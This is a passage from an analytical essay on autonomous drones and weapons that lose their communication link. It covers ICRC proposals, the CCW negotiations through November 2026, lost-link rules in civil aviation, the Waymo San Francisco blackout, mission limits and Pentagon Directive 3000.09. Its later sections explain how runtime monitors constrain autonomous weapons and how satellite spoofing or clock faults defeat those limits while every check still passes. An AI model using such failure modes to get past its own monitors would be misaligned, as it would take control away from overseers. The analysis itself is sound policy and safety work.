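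Such *mission limits*, which people set before launch and the drone enforces on board, cap the damage that a mistake can do. A drone that may attack only once, within ten minutes and inside a square 2 kilometres on each side, can make at most one mistaken strike within that square. The limits do not make the drone better at telling a tank from a tractor, so the ICRC also wants to restrict the kinds of target.

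The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three reasons for banning weapons that target people. First, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It could attack civilians, or soldiers whom the law protects because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. A soldier can gain this protection by raising his hands, and the software would have to recognise this immediately. Second, police forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

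The ICRC would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military *by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. The law also permits attacks on objects that become military objectives through their use, location or intended purpose. A bus carrying soldiers is a military objective because of its use and may be an ordinary bus again by the time the drone arrives, whereas a tank's status does not depend on its current use. The restriction therefore suits a disconnected weapon, because it removes many of the cases in which new information from outside would change the decision.

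These demands lead to quite different results for weapons that forces have used or tested:

| Weapon and use | If a person must be able to intervene throughout | Under the ICRC's bans and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee, after its crew has locked on to a building | Fails once the link is lost | Outside the rules, because people selected the target |
| Phalanx, firing at incoming missiles | Passes, with its operator on board | Passes if no civilians are present, since missiles are military by nature |
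| Harpy, hunting radars out of contact | Fails | Could pass against military radars, within limits on area and time and with no civilians nearby |
| Hornet, selecting vehicles out of contact | Fails | Could pass against tanks away from civilians; fails against a civilian lorry carrying army supplies |
| The ten drones near Bakhmut | Fails | Banned if the software was meant to find people |

A rule that a person must always be able to intervene would apply to ordinary terminal guidance, which the ICRC's rules would not restrict. Those rules would most heavily restrict drones that search for infantry or supply traffic.

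### What the UN draft requires

Governments have discussed these demands under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. In den Bosch guided its discussions using a draft that he kept revising. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that "context-appropriate" human judgement and control received particular attention in 2025.

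The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon fits this description even if an operator has set its target parameters. A drone that searches for targets from a list of vehicle types therefore counts as autonomous, as it does under US policy.

The draft calls for human judgement and control but does not require a person to watch every attack. Instead, it lists measures that states "should" take. Four of them bear on lost communications:

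- States should limit the scale of an operation, including "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".
- They should ensure that mission parameters cannot "significantly be modified by the system without human intervention".
- They should confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects.
- They should ensure that it "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms.

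The "and/or" in the last clause allows a state to field a weapon that nobody can reach, provided that it can destroy or disable itself. A weapon with a remote off switch and no self-destruct mechanism also appears to comply, even though jamming could make the switch useless. The draft does not mention lost communications, so governments could interpret the clause either way.

Elsewhere, the draft uses stronger language and prohibits using a weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. For a disconnected drone, this prohibition may matter more than any of the listed measures, because a commander who cannot receive news of the target area would have to anticipate the attack's effects from what they know at launch.

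According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft now included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, but no longer restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked governments to restore that restriction and add a ban on weapons that a person's presence can trigger. It still considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

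Governments then cut the text in the last hours of the group's final session, which ended on the night of September 4. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The adopted report still describes autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations.

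*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"; Tan, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that governments had also removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The requirement would have ruled out a drone that finds its own target after losing its link, because nobody could review the target. The talks took place behind closed doors with the UN's cameras off. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions in the Pentagon's own 2023 directive.

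Governments interpret even this weaker text differently. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, Türkiye said that the agreed language does not require constant, direct human control at every phase and creates no new legal obligations. In another United Nations transcript, Greece told the same group that people must keep judgement and control over these weapons. It nevertheless accepted a change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Neither wording settles whether humans must exercise that control during the attack.

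### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, was responsible for deciding whether to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil delivered a statement on behalf of 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a little over half its membership. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign raised its count again in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous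 weapons*. That figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because it includes states that were only open to negotiating a binding agreement, as Jurist explains.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for governments to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*. A proposal with a 2028 deadline had broader support. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority backed it early in the week.

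Russia and the United States opposed it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate agreed that human control is important but said each state should decide what form it takes. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does.

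Løvold describes how the mandate was weakened in the final hours. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference adopted the weaker text shortly before 5 a.m.

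The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. Governments will decide whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after drafting it, and that decision will again require consensus. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the agreement as watered down, with its legal force left open. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the agreement a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

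Thöni's description is fair on procedure, since the group must now produce an instrument by a set date. But the group has no agreed list of prohibitions to work from, and opponents can still block a treaty. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention.

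Three days after the conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) headlined her published speech with the statement that no weapon or technology should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control". On December 3, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

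### Objections to a treaty

Russia is partly right that existing law is enough. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, and attacking civilians with an autonomous drone is already illegal. Treaty supporters reply that these duties are too general. The law does not specify how long a drone may search alone or how large an area it may cover, and lawyers who accept the same duty under Article 57 disagree about what it requires of a disconnected weapon. The ICRC wants a rule against targeting people because it would go beyond existing law, and Russia opposes it for the same reason. Such a rule would also be easier to apply than the general duties.

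Critics also doubt that anyone could verify compliance. A drone that needs a pilot's confirmation may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and its makers can add or remove that requirement with new software. Inspectors would therefore learn very little from counting drones. One reply is that the laws of war seldom depend on inspection. The CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors, and nobody can check in advance that an army will spare civilians. Evidence usually comes later, from witnesses and wreckage, as it did with the captured V2Us and the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia.

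This reply works better for some rules than for others. Wreckage can show that a drone was able to recognise people, and its location may show that the drone left its permitted area. It is much less likely to show whether an operator could have intervened during the flight. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks the current proposals neglect enforcement altogether. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) summarises his argument that the proposals do not close the accountability gap when weapons operate without links to people.

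Another objection is that militaries are moving faster than the talks. Russia has reportedly killed civilians with a fully autonomous drone, and the United States is setting up a command for autonomous warfare. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, sees such use as a reason for urgency. In the statement Løvold quotes, she says that delaying a treaty puts civilians at risk.

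The history of landmines shows that states can ban a weapon already in use, but that the ban may not hold among states that expect to fight a country outside it. After disappointing talks under the CCW, a group of states negotiated a separate treaty in 1997 banning anti-personnel mines, which armies had used for decades. Russia, China and the United States never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the treaty.

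For armies under electronic attack, the strongest objection to a treaty is that it would reward jamming. If a weapon had to stop whenever its operator lost the ability to intervene, an enemy could defeat it with a jammer alone. The side with the stronger jammers would gain most, and a law-abiding army would have to forgo attacks that its opponent could still carry out. This is a serious problem for a rule strictly requiring that operators be able to intervene.

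Loss of communications is a weaker objection to limits set in advance than to a continuing human role, because such limits can work without a link. Under them, a defender without communications could still send an autonomous drone after tanks in an area with no civilians. A pilot could also lock a drone on to a soldier and let it finish the approach through jamming, because a person would have chosen the target.

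The ICRC's proposals would still have military drawbacks. A defender whose communications are jammed could not use drones that target infantry on their own, although infantry may be the main threat. The requirement that no civilians be present would also rule out autonomous attacks in many towns and on busy supply roads. If Ukraine accepted these rules and Russia did not, only Ukraine would be at a disadvantage. The ICRC argues for the rules because autonomous attacks endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and this danger is just as great when the side launching the drones is being jammed.

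## The case for building the limits into the machine

A drone that has lost its link has to enforce its limits by itself, whether they come from a treaty or a cautious commander. Many engineers think it can, because its sensors and computer keep working without a radio signal. *Disciplined Autonomy* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal by the drone-defence specialist Bill Edwards, describes mature AI systems as "bounded executors of human intent".

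Engineers built limits into machines long before AI. A lift's brake needs electric power to stay open, so if the power fails, the brake closes and stops the lift. Engineers call this design fail-safe because the machine moves to a harmless state without anyone's help. A drone in the air has no state as harmless as a stopped lift, so its designers have to choose among several imperfect ones.

### Choosing a lost-link behaviour

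Radio signals often fade for a moment, so the software first has to establish that the link has failed. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, that set a "decision time" for this. If the link is still too poor for the pilot to manage the flight safely once that time has passed, the aircraft enters a lost-link state. The right length depends on the airspace. A short decision time makes a drone abandon flights over brief fades, but a long one lets it travel far with nobody in control. At 100 km/h, it covers about 280 metres in ten seconds and 1.7 kilometres in a minute. When the signal comes back, the aircraft cannot leave the lost-link state until the pilot acts, which prevents a flickering link from switching it back and forth between two plans.

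Many civil drones then return to where they took off. This requires a correct position and enough battery, and the flight back can take much longer than the flight out. A drone with an airspeed of 100 km/h covers 20 kilometres in 12 minutes in still air but needs 20 minutes against a 40 km/h headwind. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss warn in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* that automation can hide a shrinking safety margin, because it compensates for wind so smoothly that a pilot may not notice the drone nearing its mechanical limits. In war, returning is also dangerous because anyone who follows the drone home finds its crew.

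Loitering, or circling until the link returns, suits short outages, but it drains the battery and, if a jammer caused the outage, may keep the drone within the jammer's range. Landing needs clear ground, which the drone may be unable to confirm. Landing behind enemy lines also lets the enemy capture the drone, and their specialists can learn a good deal from it, as Ukrainian specialists did from Russia's V2U drones.

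An armed drone can also disarm itself. That prevents an explosion, but the aircraft still has to come down, and people who find it cannot tell that the charge is safe. The remaining option is to continue the mission. This reveals nothing about the crew and gives the enemy no intact drone, but it depends entirely on the earlier decision still being right.

Designers can combine these behaviours. A drone might climb to regain its line of sight, circle for two minutes, and then fly to a meeting point well away from its crew. But an enemy who works out the sequence can exploit it. If a drone always goes home after 30 seconds without a signal, the enemy can send it home by jamming the signal for that long.

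### Civil aviation's lost-link rules

Civil aviation puts more weight on making sure other people know in advance what an aircraft will do when it loses its link than on finding the ideal behaviour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) introduced lost-link procedures for air traffic controllers. Under the notice, a link is lost if either the aircraft stops receiving commands or the pilot stops receiving its status. Each aircraft needs a procedure that sets out at least its route, its altitudes, where it will circle, how people will communicate, and where it will deliberately end its flight if nobody can recover it.

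Controllers have this procedure at their desks before a link fails. When one does, some aircraft automatically transmit the code 7400. The controller looks up the procedure and manages other traffic so the aircraft can carry it out. The FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, part of the current controllers' order, retains these steps and directs controllers to follow emergency rules if the aircraft departs from its procedure. According to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, the United Kingdom has adopted the same code, but ICAO has not.

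When the link to a drone fails, air traffic controllers need time to move other aircraft out of its way, in effect exercising the judgement that the pilot no longer can. Simulations with US controllers suggest that they should get the details within two minutes of the failure, and that the drone should not turn for at least another four. A drone at 100 km/h would fly 10 kilometres in those six minutes.

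Armed forces can adopt only part of this civil practice. Publishing a civil drone's route protects it because everyone who knows the route wants to avoid a collision, but enemies would use a military drone's published route to ambush it.

Onboard safety software can also work against people who try to intervene. Diotalevi (2026), in *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, represents the international federation of air traffic controllers on ICAO's drone panel. He reports that collision-avoidance software stays active after the link fails, so a drone may automatically swerve away from a military aircraft sent to inspect it. The panel's amendments would warn intercepting pilots about this and add a radio phrase, "LOST C2 LINK", to explain the drone's condition. ("C2" means command and control.)

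Few of these international rules apply yet. Diotalevi (2025) reported that ICAO first planned to introduce its standards for remotely piloted aircraft in November 2026, then postponed them to November 2028. Its Air Navigation Commission has since recommended delaying the part on flight operations until November 2030. Diotalevi led a "stress test" of the whole package, in which experts talked through scenarios to look for gaps and found mostly minor ones. But at the request of ICAO's secretariat, the exercise did not examine whether the rules were safe.

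The United States is also writing rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The proposal would require operators to ensure robust communications coverage, particularly for lost-link cases, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. As the drone-software company AirData summarises it, a drone would also have to continuously compare its actual position with its declared plan and alert the operator to any deviation. The alert cannot reach the operator if the link has failed, so the drone also needs a response it can carry out alone. The final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

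### The San Francisco power cut

Ground vehicles seem to have an easier option, since they can stop. On December 20, 2025, a substation failure cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days on the road, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

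The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says that requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and that some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how often cars waited at dark signals.

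*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that one stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency thinks many more went unrecorded because its staff were busy with the emergency.

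Both accounts can be right. Nearly all the stops resolved themselves, but one stationary car can block an ambulance in a narrow street.

It is less clear to what extent the cars had lost their connections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by LightSource, said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. The later filing attributes the delays only to the number of requests. If that is correct, many cars had a working connection but nobody was free to answer. A waiting car stays put in either case, so designers have to plan for overloaded operators as well as lost connections. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software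 failure in the cars.

Stopping is sensible for a single car that cannot determine how to proceed, but a fleet that stops at once can jam a city. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car independently.

Waymo has changed its system so that staff can mark a region as blacked out. Its cars then have less need to send queries about dark signals, a product manager explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should ease the overload, but the message has to reach the cars, and an earthquake could destroy the network that carries it. A car that could infer a blackout from several dark signals in a row would not need the message.

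At a public hearing in March 2026, city supervisors doubted that the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). San Francisco wants the state to require companies to have emergency plans and test them in exercises with local agencies, with stricter rules for larger fleets. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

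### Limits for the drone at 20 kilometres

An attack drone that continues after losing its link needs tighter rules than a taxi. Suppose that a pilot has chosen a self-propelled gun as the target, and that the link fails when the drone, flying at 100 km/h, is still 20 kilometres and 12 minutes away. Its commander might allow it to continue within these mission limits:

- It may attack only inside a square 2 kilometres on each side, centred on the gun's last known position.
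- It may attack only within 15 minutes of losing the link.
- It may attack only self-propelled guns.
- Its recognition software must give the object a score of at least 0.95 out of 1 in 20 consecutive video frames.
- It may attack once.
- If it finds no target in time, it must disarm and come down in an empty field that people chose before launch.

The area limit compares the drone's position with the corners of the square. Civil crews use the same method and call it a geofence. CAP Drone Wiki's *Fly Away* checklist tells drone crews to program one before take-off where possible. It also tells crews flying near controlled airspace to get the airport's telephone number so they can warn someone if the drone escapes.

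Choosing the size of the square is harder. A gun that drives off at 30 km/h when the link fails can be 6 kilometres away when the drone arrives. To be sure of finding it, the drone would have to search a circle of 113 square kilometres, 28 times the area of the square. Searching only the square relies on the gun having stayed put, and the drone should give up if it has not.

The time limit leaves three minutes for the search. It also caps how long the commander's information can age before an attack.

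Raising the required score should prevent some mistaken attacks, but the drone will also pass over more real guns. Requiring 20 frames in a row adds less protection than it seems to, because a camera running at 30 frames a second records them in less than a second, and a tractor that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

The cap on attacks, which works well for a single drone, works poorly for a group. If a unit sends ten drones and allows each one attack, they may attack ten different vehicles. A shared limit would require the drones to exchange records of their attacks, which jamming may prevent. As with the taxis, rules that suit each machine can produce a bad result when many machines follow them.

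### The runtime monitor

The main software on such a drone may be too complicated to test in every situation it could meet. Engineers therefore add a *runtime monitor*, a simple, separately tested program that overrides the main software when the drone is about to break a limit. Several times a second, the monitor reads the time and the drone's position and speed, and predicts its path over the next few seconds. If it predicts that the drone will break a limit, it hands control to an equally simple backup program that disarms the drone and turns it away.

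A drone flying at 100 km/h that needs three seconds to turn will travel 83 metres in that time, so the monitor must take over at least that far inside the boundary. If it takes over much earlier, it will abort attacks that would have stayed within the limits.

Crewed aircraft already carry this kind of protection. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have had a system that compares their predicted path with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, the system rolls it upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The task suits a monitor unusually well because the aircraft should never hit the ground, and climbing is almost always the right way to avoid it.

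In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and SRI International tested a monitor that hands control of a drone to a backup program to prevent accidents. In about 100 hours of simulated flight, the backup program took over from a surveillance drone's main software more than 100 times. The drone still crashed more than 30 times because the computer did not run the backup program soon enough after the monitor triggered the handover. This delay matters for cheap drones, where the monitor may share a small chip with the software it checks.

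### What happens when the sensors are wrong

A limit is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Three faults affect the example drone in different ways:

| Limit | Satellite navigation spoofed | Clock wrong | Camera obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Fails: the drone may be kilometres outside the square while its software computes a position inside | Works, unless the drone estimates its position from speed and time | Works with satellite navigation; fails if the drone navigates by landmarks |
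| Time | Works with an onboard timer; fails if the drone takes the time from satellites | Fails: the deadline comes too early or too late | Works, and ends the search |
| Target type | Works, but may select a gun in the wrong place | Works | Drone cannot identify the target, or may misidentify what it half sees |
| Required score | Works | Works | Scores usually fall and prevent an attack, but a bad image can still score highly |
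| One attack | Works, perhaps in the wrong place | Works | Works |
| Runtime monitor | Fails if it uses the same position as the main software | Fails if it uses the same clock | Still enforces area, time and number of attacks |

Spoofing is the most dangerous of the three because it can move the attack without triggering any other limit. If a false signal shifts the drone's computed position by 5 kilometres, the permitted square shifts by the same distance. The drone may then find a self-propelled gun belonging to its own side, recognise its type correctly and attack it on time.

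The monitor can guard against this by estimating the drone's position separately, from its airspeed and accelerometers, though these estimates become less accurate as the flight goes on. A timer gives a much cruder guarantee that does not depend on satellites. In still air, a drone that flies at 100 km/h for 15 minutes cannot get more than 25 kilometres from where it lost its link. But a circle of that radius covers about 1,960 square kilometres, nearly 500 times the area of the approved square.

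An ordinary quartz clock gains or loses a second or two a day, so drift hardly matters over a 15-minute flight. A clock that resets after a power fault, or accepts a false time from a spoofed satellite signal, could be wrong by hours. Spoofing cannot affect a countdown that starts when the link fails and that no outside signal can adjust. For the countdown to survive a reset as well, the drone has to store the remaining time in permanent memory and disarm if it cannot read that record. The count of attacks needs the same protection.

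A drone should end its attack if its camera is obscured, because it can no longer identify its target. The problem is worse if the drone is also being spoofed, because a drone that checks its position against landmarks can no longer do so.

Engineers can program the drone to disarm whenever its sources disagree by more than a set amount. This makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it also lets an enemy stop the drone by feeding it a false signal. Allowing more disagreement lets more attacks succeed, but it also gives the enemy more room to redirect them. Engineering cannot remove this trade-off, so someone has to decide how many failed missions to accept for each mistaken attack prevented, and the answer should be different over open sea than beside a village.

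### Choices inside the limits

Critics accept that limits restrict where a mistake can happen, but object that they do not ensure the drone chooses the right target. If the example drone finds a piece of farm machinery inside the square, gives it a score of 0.97 and destroys it in the thirteenth minute, it has stayed within every limit on area, time and number, so the monitor would not have intervened. The monitor can check position and time because those checks are simple. A program that could reliably tell a gun from farm machinery would be more complex, and as difficult to test as the targeting software it was meant to check.

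Edwards, who favours bounded autonomy, writes in *Small Wars Journal* that it is an "automation illusion" to assume that a machine's classification amounts to meaningful judgement. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) raise a legal objection that applies to autonomous drones and weapons as well as office software. They argue that limits an organisation writes for its own AI may fix what the system can reach but do not settle the authority under which it acts. Even if a drone never leaves its permitted area, that does not show that anyone had the right to approve an attack there.

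Engineers can reply that well-chosen limits also give the software fewer chances to choose the wrong target. Suppose the countryside around the gun has one civilian vehicle for every 2 square kilometres, and the software would mistake 1% of them for the gun. The approved square contains two such vehicles, so inspecting both would carry about a 2% chance of at least one mistake. The larger circle, which allows for the gun having moved, contains about 56. Inspecting them all would raise the chance to about 43%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

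This is a good answer for empty ground or open sea, if the commander knows who is there. It is weaker where there are more civilians. A square of the same size in a town might contain 1,000 vehicles, and the same software would mistake about ten of them for the gun. Shrinking the square enough to make a mistake unlikely would leave the drone almost nowhere to search. By the engineers' own reasoning, a drone used in a town should therefore disarm when it loses its link, unless a person has already locked it on to a target.

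## Does an approval given before launch still count once the link is lost?

When a pilot locks a drone on to a target and the link then fails, the attack is justified only if the pilot's choice is still valid when the drone arrives. Horowitz regards the order to attack as the human decision, so in his view losing the link does not undo it. Treaty supporters reply that the duty to suspend an attack lasts until impact. The disagreement is partly about principle and partly about what the commander approved and how long the facts behind that approval stay true.

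### What a commander approves

A commander can approve an attack on a particular object, on a type of object, or on anything hostile in an area.

To approve an attack on a particular self-propelled gun, someone must have seen it, judged it to be military and looked at what was around it. The approval goes out of date if the crew surrenders, if civilians come close, or if the gun drives away and the drone finds a different one. Any of these can happen within minutes. As long as the drone's camera keeps the gun in view, at least there is little doubt that it is the same gun.

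A commander who approves attacks on "any self-propelled gun in this square" is approving a rule for choosing targets, without having seen the gun that the drone will destroy or the people next to it. The rule rests on general knowledge of the area, such as that the enemy keeps such guns there and that the villagers have left. That knowledge may stay correct for weeks, since an evacuated village can remain empty all winter, but it can also become wrong within an hour if refugees take a new road, friendly troops advance or a ceasefire begins. A drone that is out of contact will not receive the news.

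Approving attacks on anything hostile leaves even more to the software. Whether a person or a pickup truck is hostile often depends on what they are doing at the time, which nobody can judge before launch. The approval in the reported test near Bakhmut seems to have been close to this.

Horowitz's argument is therefore convincing when the commander approves a particular object that someone has recently looked at. A commander who approves a type of object is instead accepting whatever mistakes the rule produces in that area. This may be reasonable at sea or in an empty border zone, but it isn't a judgement about the vehicle that the drone eventually hits, even if the link fails only a second before impact.

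### How fast an approval ages

A simple model shows how quickly the approval of a particular object can go out of date. Suppose that a pilot sees no civilians near the target when the link fails, and that civilians arrive at random, on average once every 30 minutes. The chance that at least one has arrived after *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−t/30). The drone that loses its link 1 kilometre from the target arrives after 36 seconds, when the chance that a civilian has arrived is about 2%. The drone that loses it 20 kilometres away arrives after 12 minutes, when the chance is about 33%.

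The 30 minutes is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Civilians arrive on average | Scene changed after 36 seconds (1 km) | Scene changed after 12 minutes (20 km) |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 minutes, as on a busy street | 11% | 91% |
| Once in 30 minutes, as on a quiet road | 2% | 33% |
| Once in 10 hours, as in remote country | 0.1% | 2% |

Twelve minutes in remote country carry the same risk as 36 seconds on the quiet road, so a single time limit for all missions would be too strict in some places and too loose in others. A commander who will accept a 5% chance that the scene has changed could let a drone fly alone for about 51 kilometres towards a target in remote country, 2.6 kilometres towards one on the quiet road, and 430 metres towards one on the busy street.

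In the model, people arrive independently and at a steady rate, but in reality they often travel together. If the same number of civilians came in groups of five, one group every 150 minutes, the chance of a change during the 12-minute flight would fall from 33% to 8%, but each change would put five people in danger instead of one. Arrival rates also vary with curfews, market days and the end of a working shift. Fighting changes them too. An explosion may empty a road or bring rescuers to it, so a second drone could meet far more people than its crew expected.

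The model also includes arrivals but not departures. If visitors to the quiet road stay for about ten minutes on average, the chance that someone is there when the drone arrives after 12 minutes is 21%, and it never rises above 28%, however long the flight lasts. Once the chance levels off, the pilot's last look adds nothing to what the road's usual traffic already shows.

Finally, the model assumes that the pilot's last look was accurate. A camera pointed at a building doesn't show the people inside. If a family was already in the cellar, the approval was wrong from the start, and a working link might not have helped.

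An attack on a changed scene may still be lawful if the newcomers are outside the range of the blast or the target is important enough to justify the risk to them. The drone's software might also detect the newcomers. If it detected nine arrivals in ten and broke off the attack each time, the 33% chance of attacking a changed scene would fall to about 3%.

### The Pentagon's rule on lost communications

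The first US policy on autonomous weapons was the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Under this rule, a drone that lost its link 20 kilometres out could still attack the gun its pilot had chosen, but it could not switch to another gun.

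The rule was a condition for skipping a special review by senior officials, so those officials could still approve a weapon designed to choose new targets when jammed. The rule also didn't apply to fully autonomous weapons. Once officials had approved a weapon as autonomous, it could select its own targets with or without a link.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains the rule, but its review requirement has much of the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip the senior review only if it has no intended autonomous mode. A drone designed to find and attack targets on its own when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review.

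The 2012 rule and the 2023 text differ in how they treat accidents. If jamming confuses a semi-autonomous drone, it could attack a vehicle nobody selected. The 2012 rule required a design that would prevent this. The 2023 text classes such an event as a failure, and lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the possible causes. It requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Lost links, which used to have an explicit design requirement, now fall under a general judgement about acceptable risk.

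The change attracted little attention. Paul Scharre, now at the Center for a New American Security, had led the group that drafted the original. In *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023), he reviewed the new text line by line and commented on the changes he considered most significant. He described the new wording on semi-autonomous weapons as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review, and did not discuss the missing rule.

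Scharre gave more weight to the geographic limit and other relevant constraints that the 2023 directive added. The 2012 directive had already required weapons to complete an attack within a time consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the attack or get further input from an operator, so without a link it has to stop. The requirement covers autonomous weapons too, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field one that is unbounded in time and geography. This is the nearest thing in US policy to an expiry date on an approval, but the directive sets no figures. A commander could intend an attack to take 15 minutes or 15 hours.

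The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon contains another limit. It includes missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. A gun moving at 30 km/h can travel 300 metres in 36 seconds, so a seeker that switches on at that point must search about 0.3 square kilometres and will probably find only that gun. After 12 minutes the area is 113 square kilometres, and the crew can no longer be confident that the first gun the drone detects is the right one. Somewhere between those two cases, a drone sent after a selected target becomes, in practice, a drone that selects its own, but the directive does not define where.

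The main differences between the two versions are these:

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its link | Must not attack targets an operator had not already selected | No separate rule, but a mode for selecting new targets makes the weapon subject to senior review |
| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
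| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, such as one formation of tanks, and never a whole class or model |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip the review | Those located at the crewed base or on the crewed vehicle they defend | Also those that defend from elsewhere through a network, and those that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| Waiver of the review | Three officials ask for it; it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may ask; no exception for the legal review |

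### The senior review

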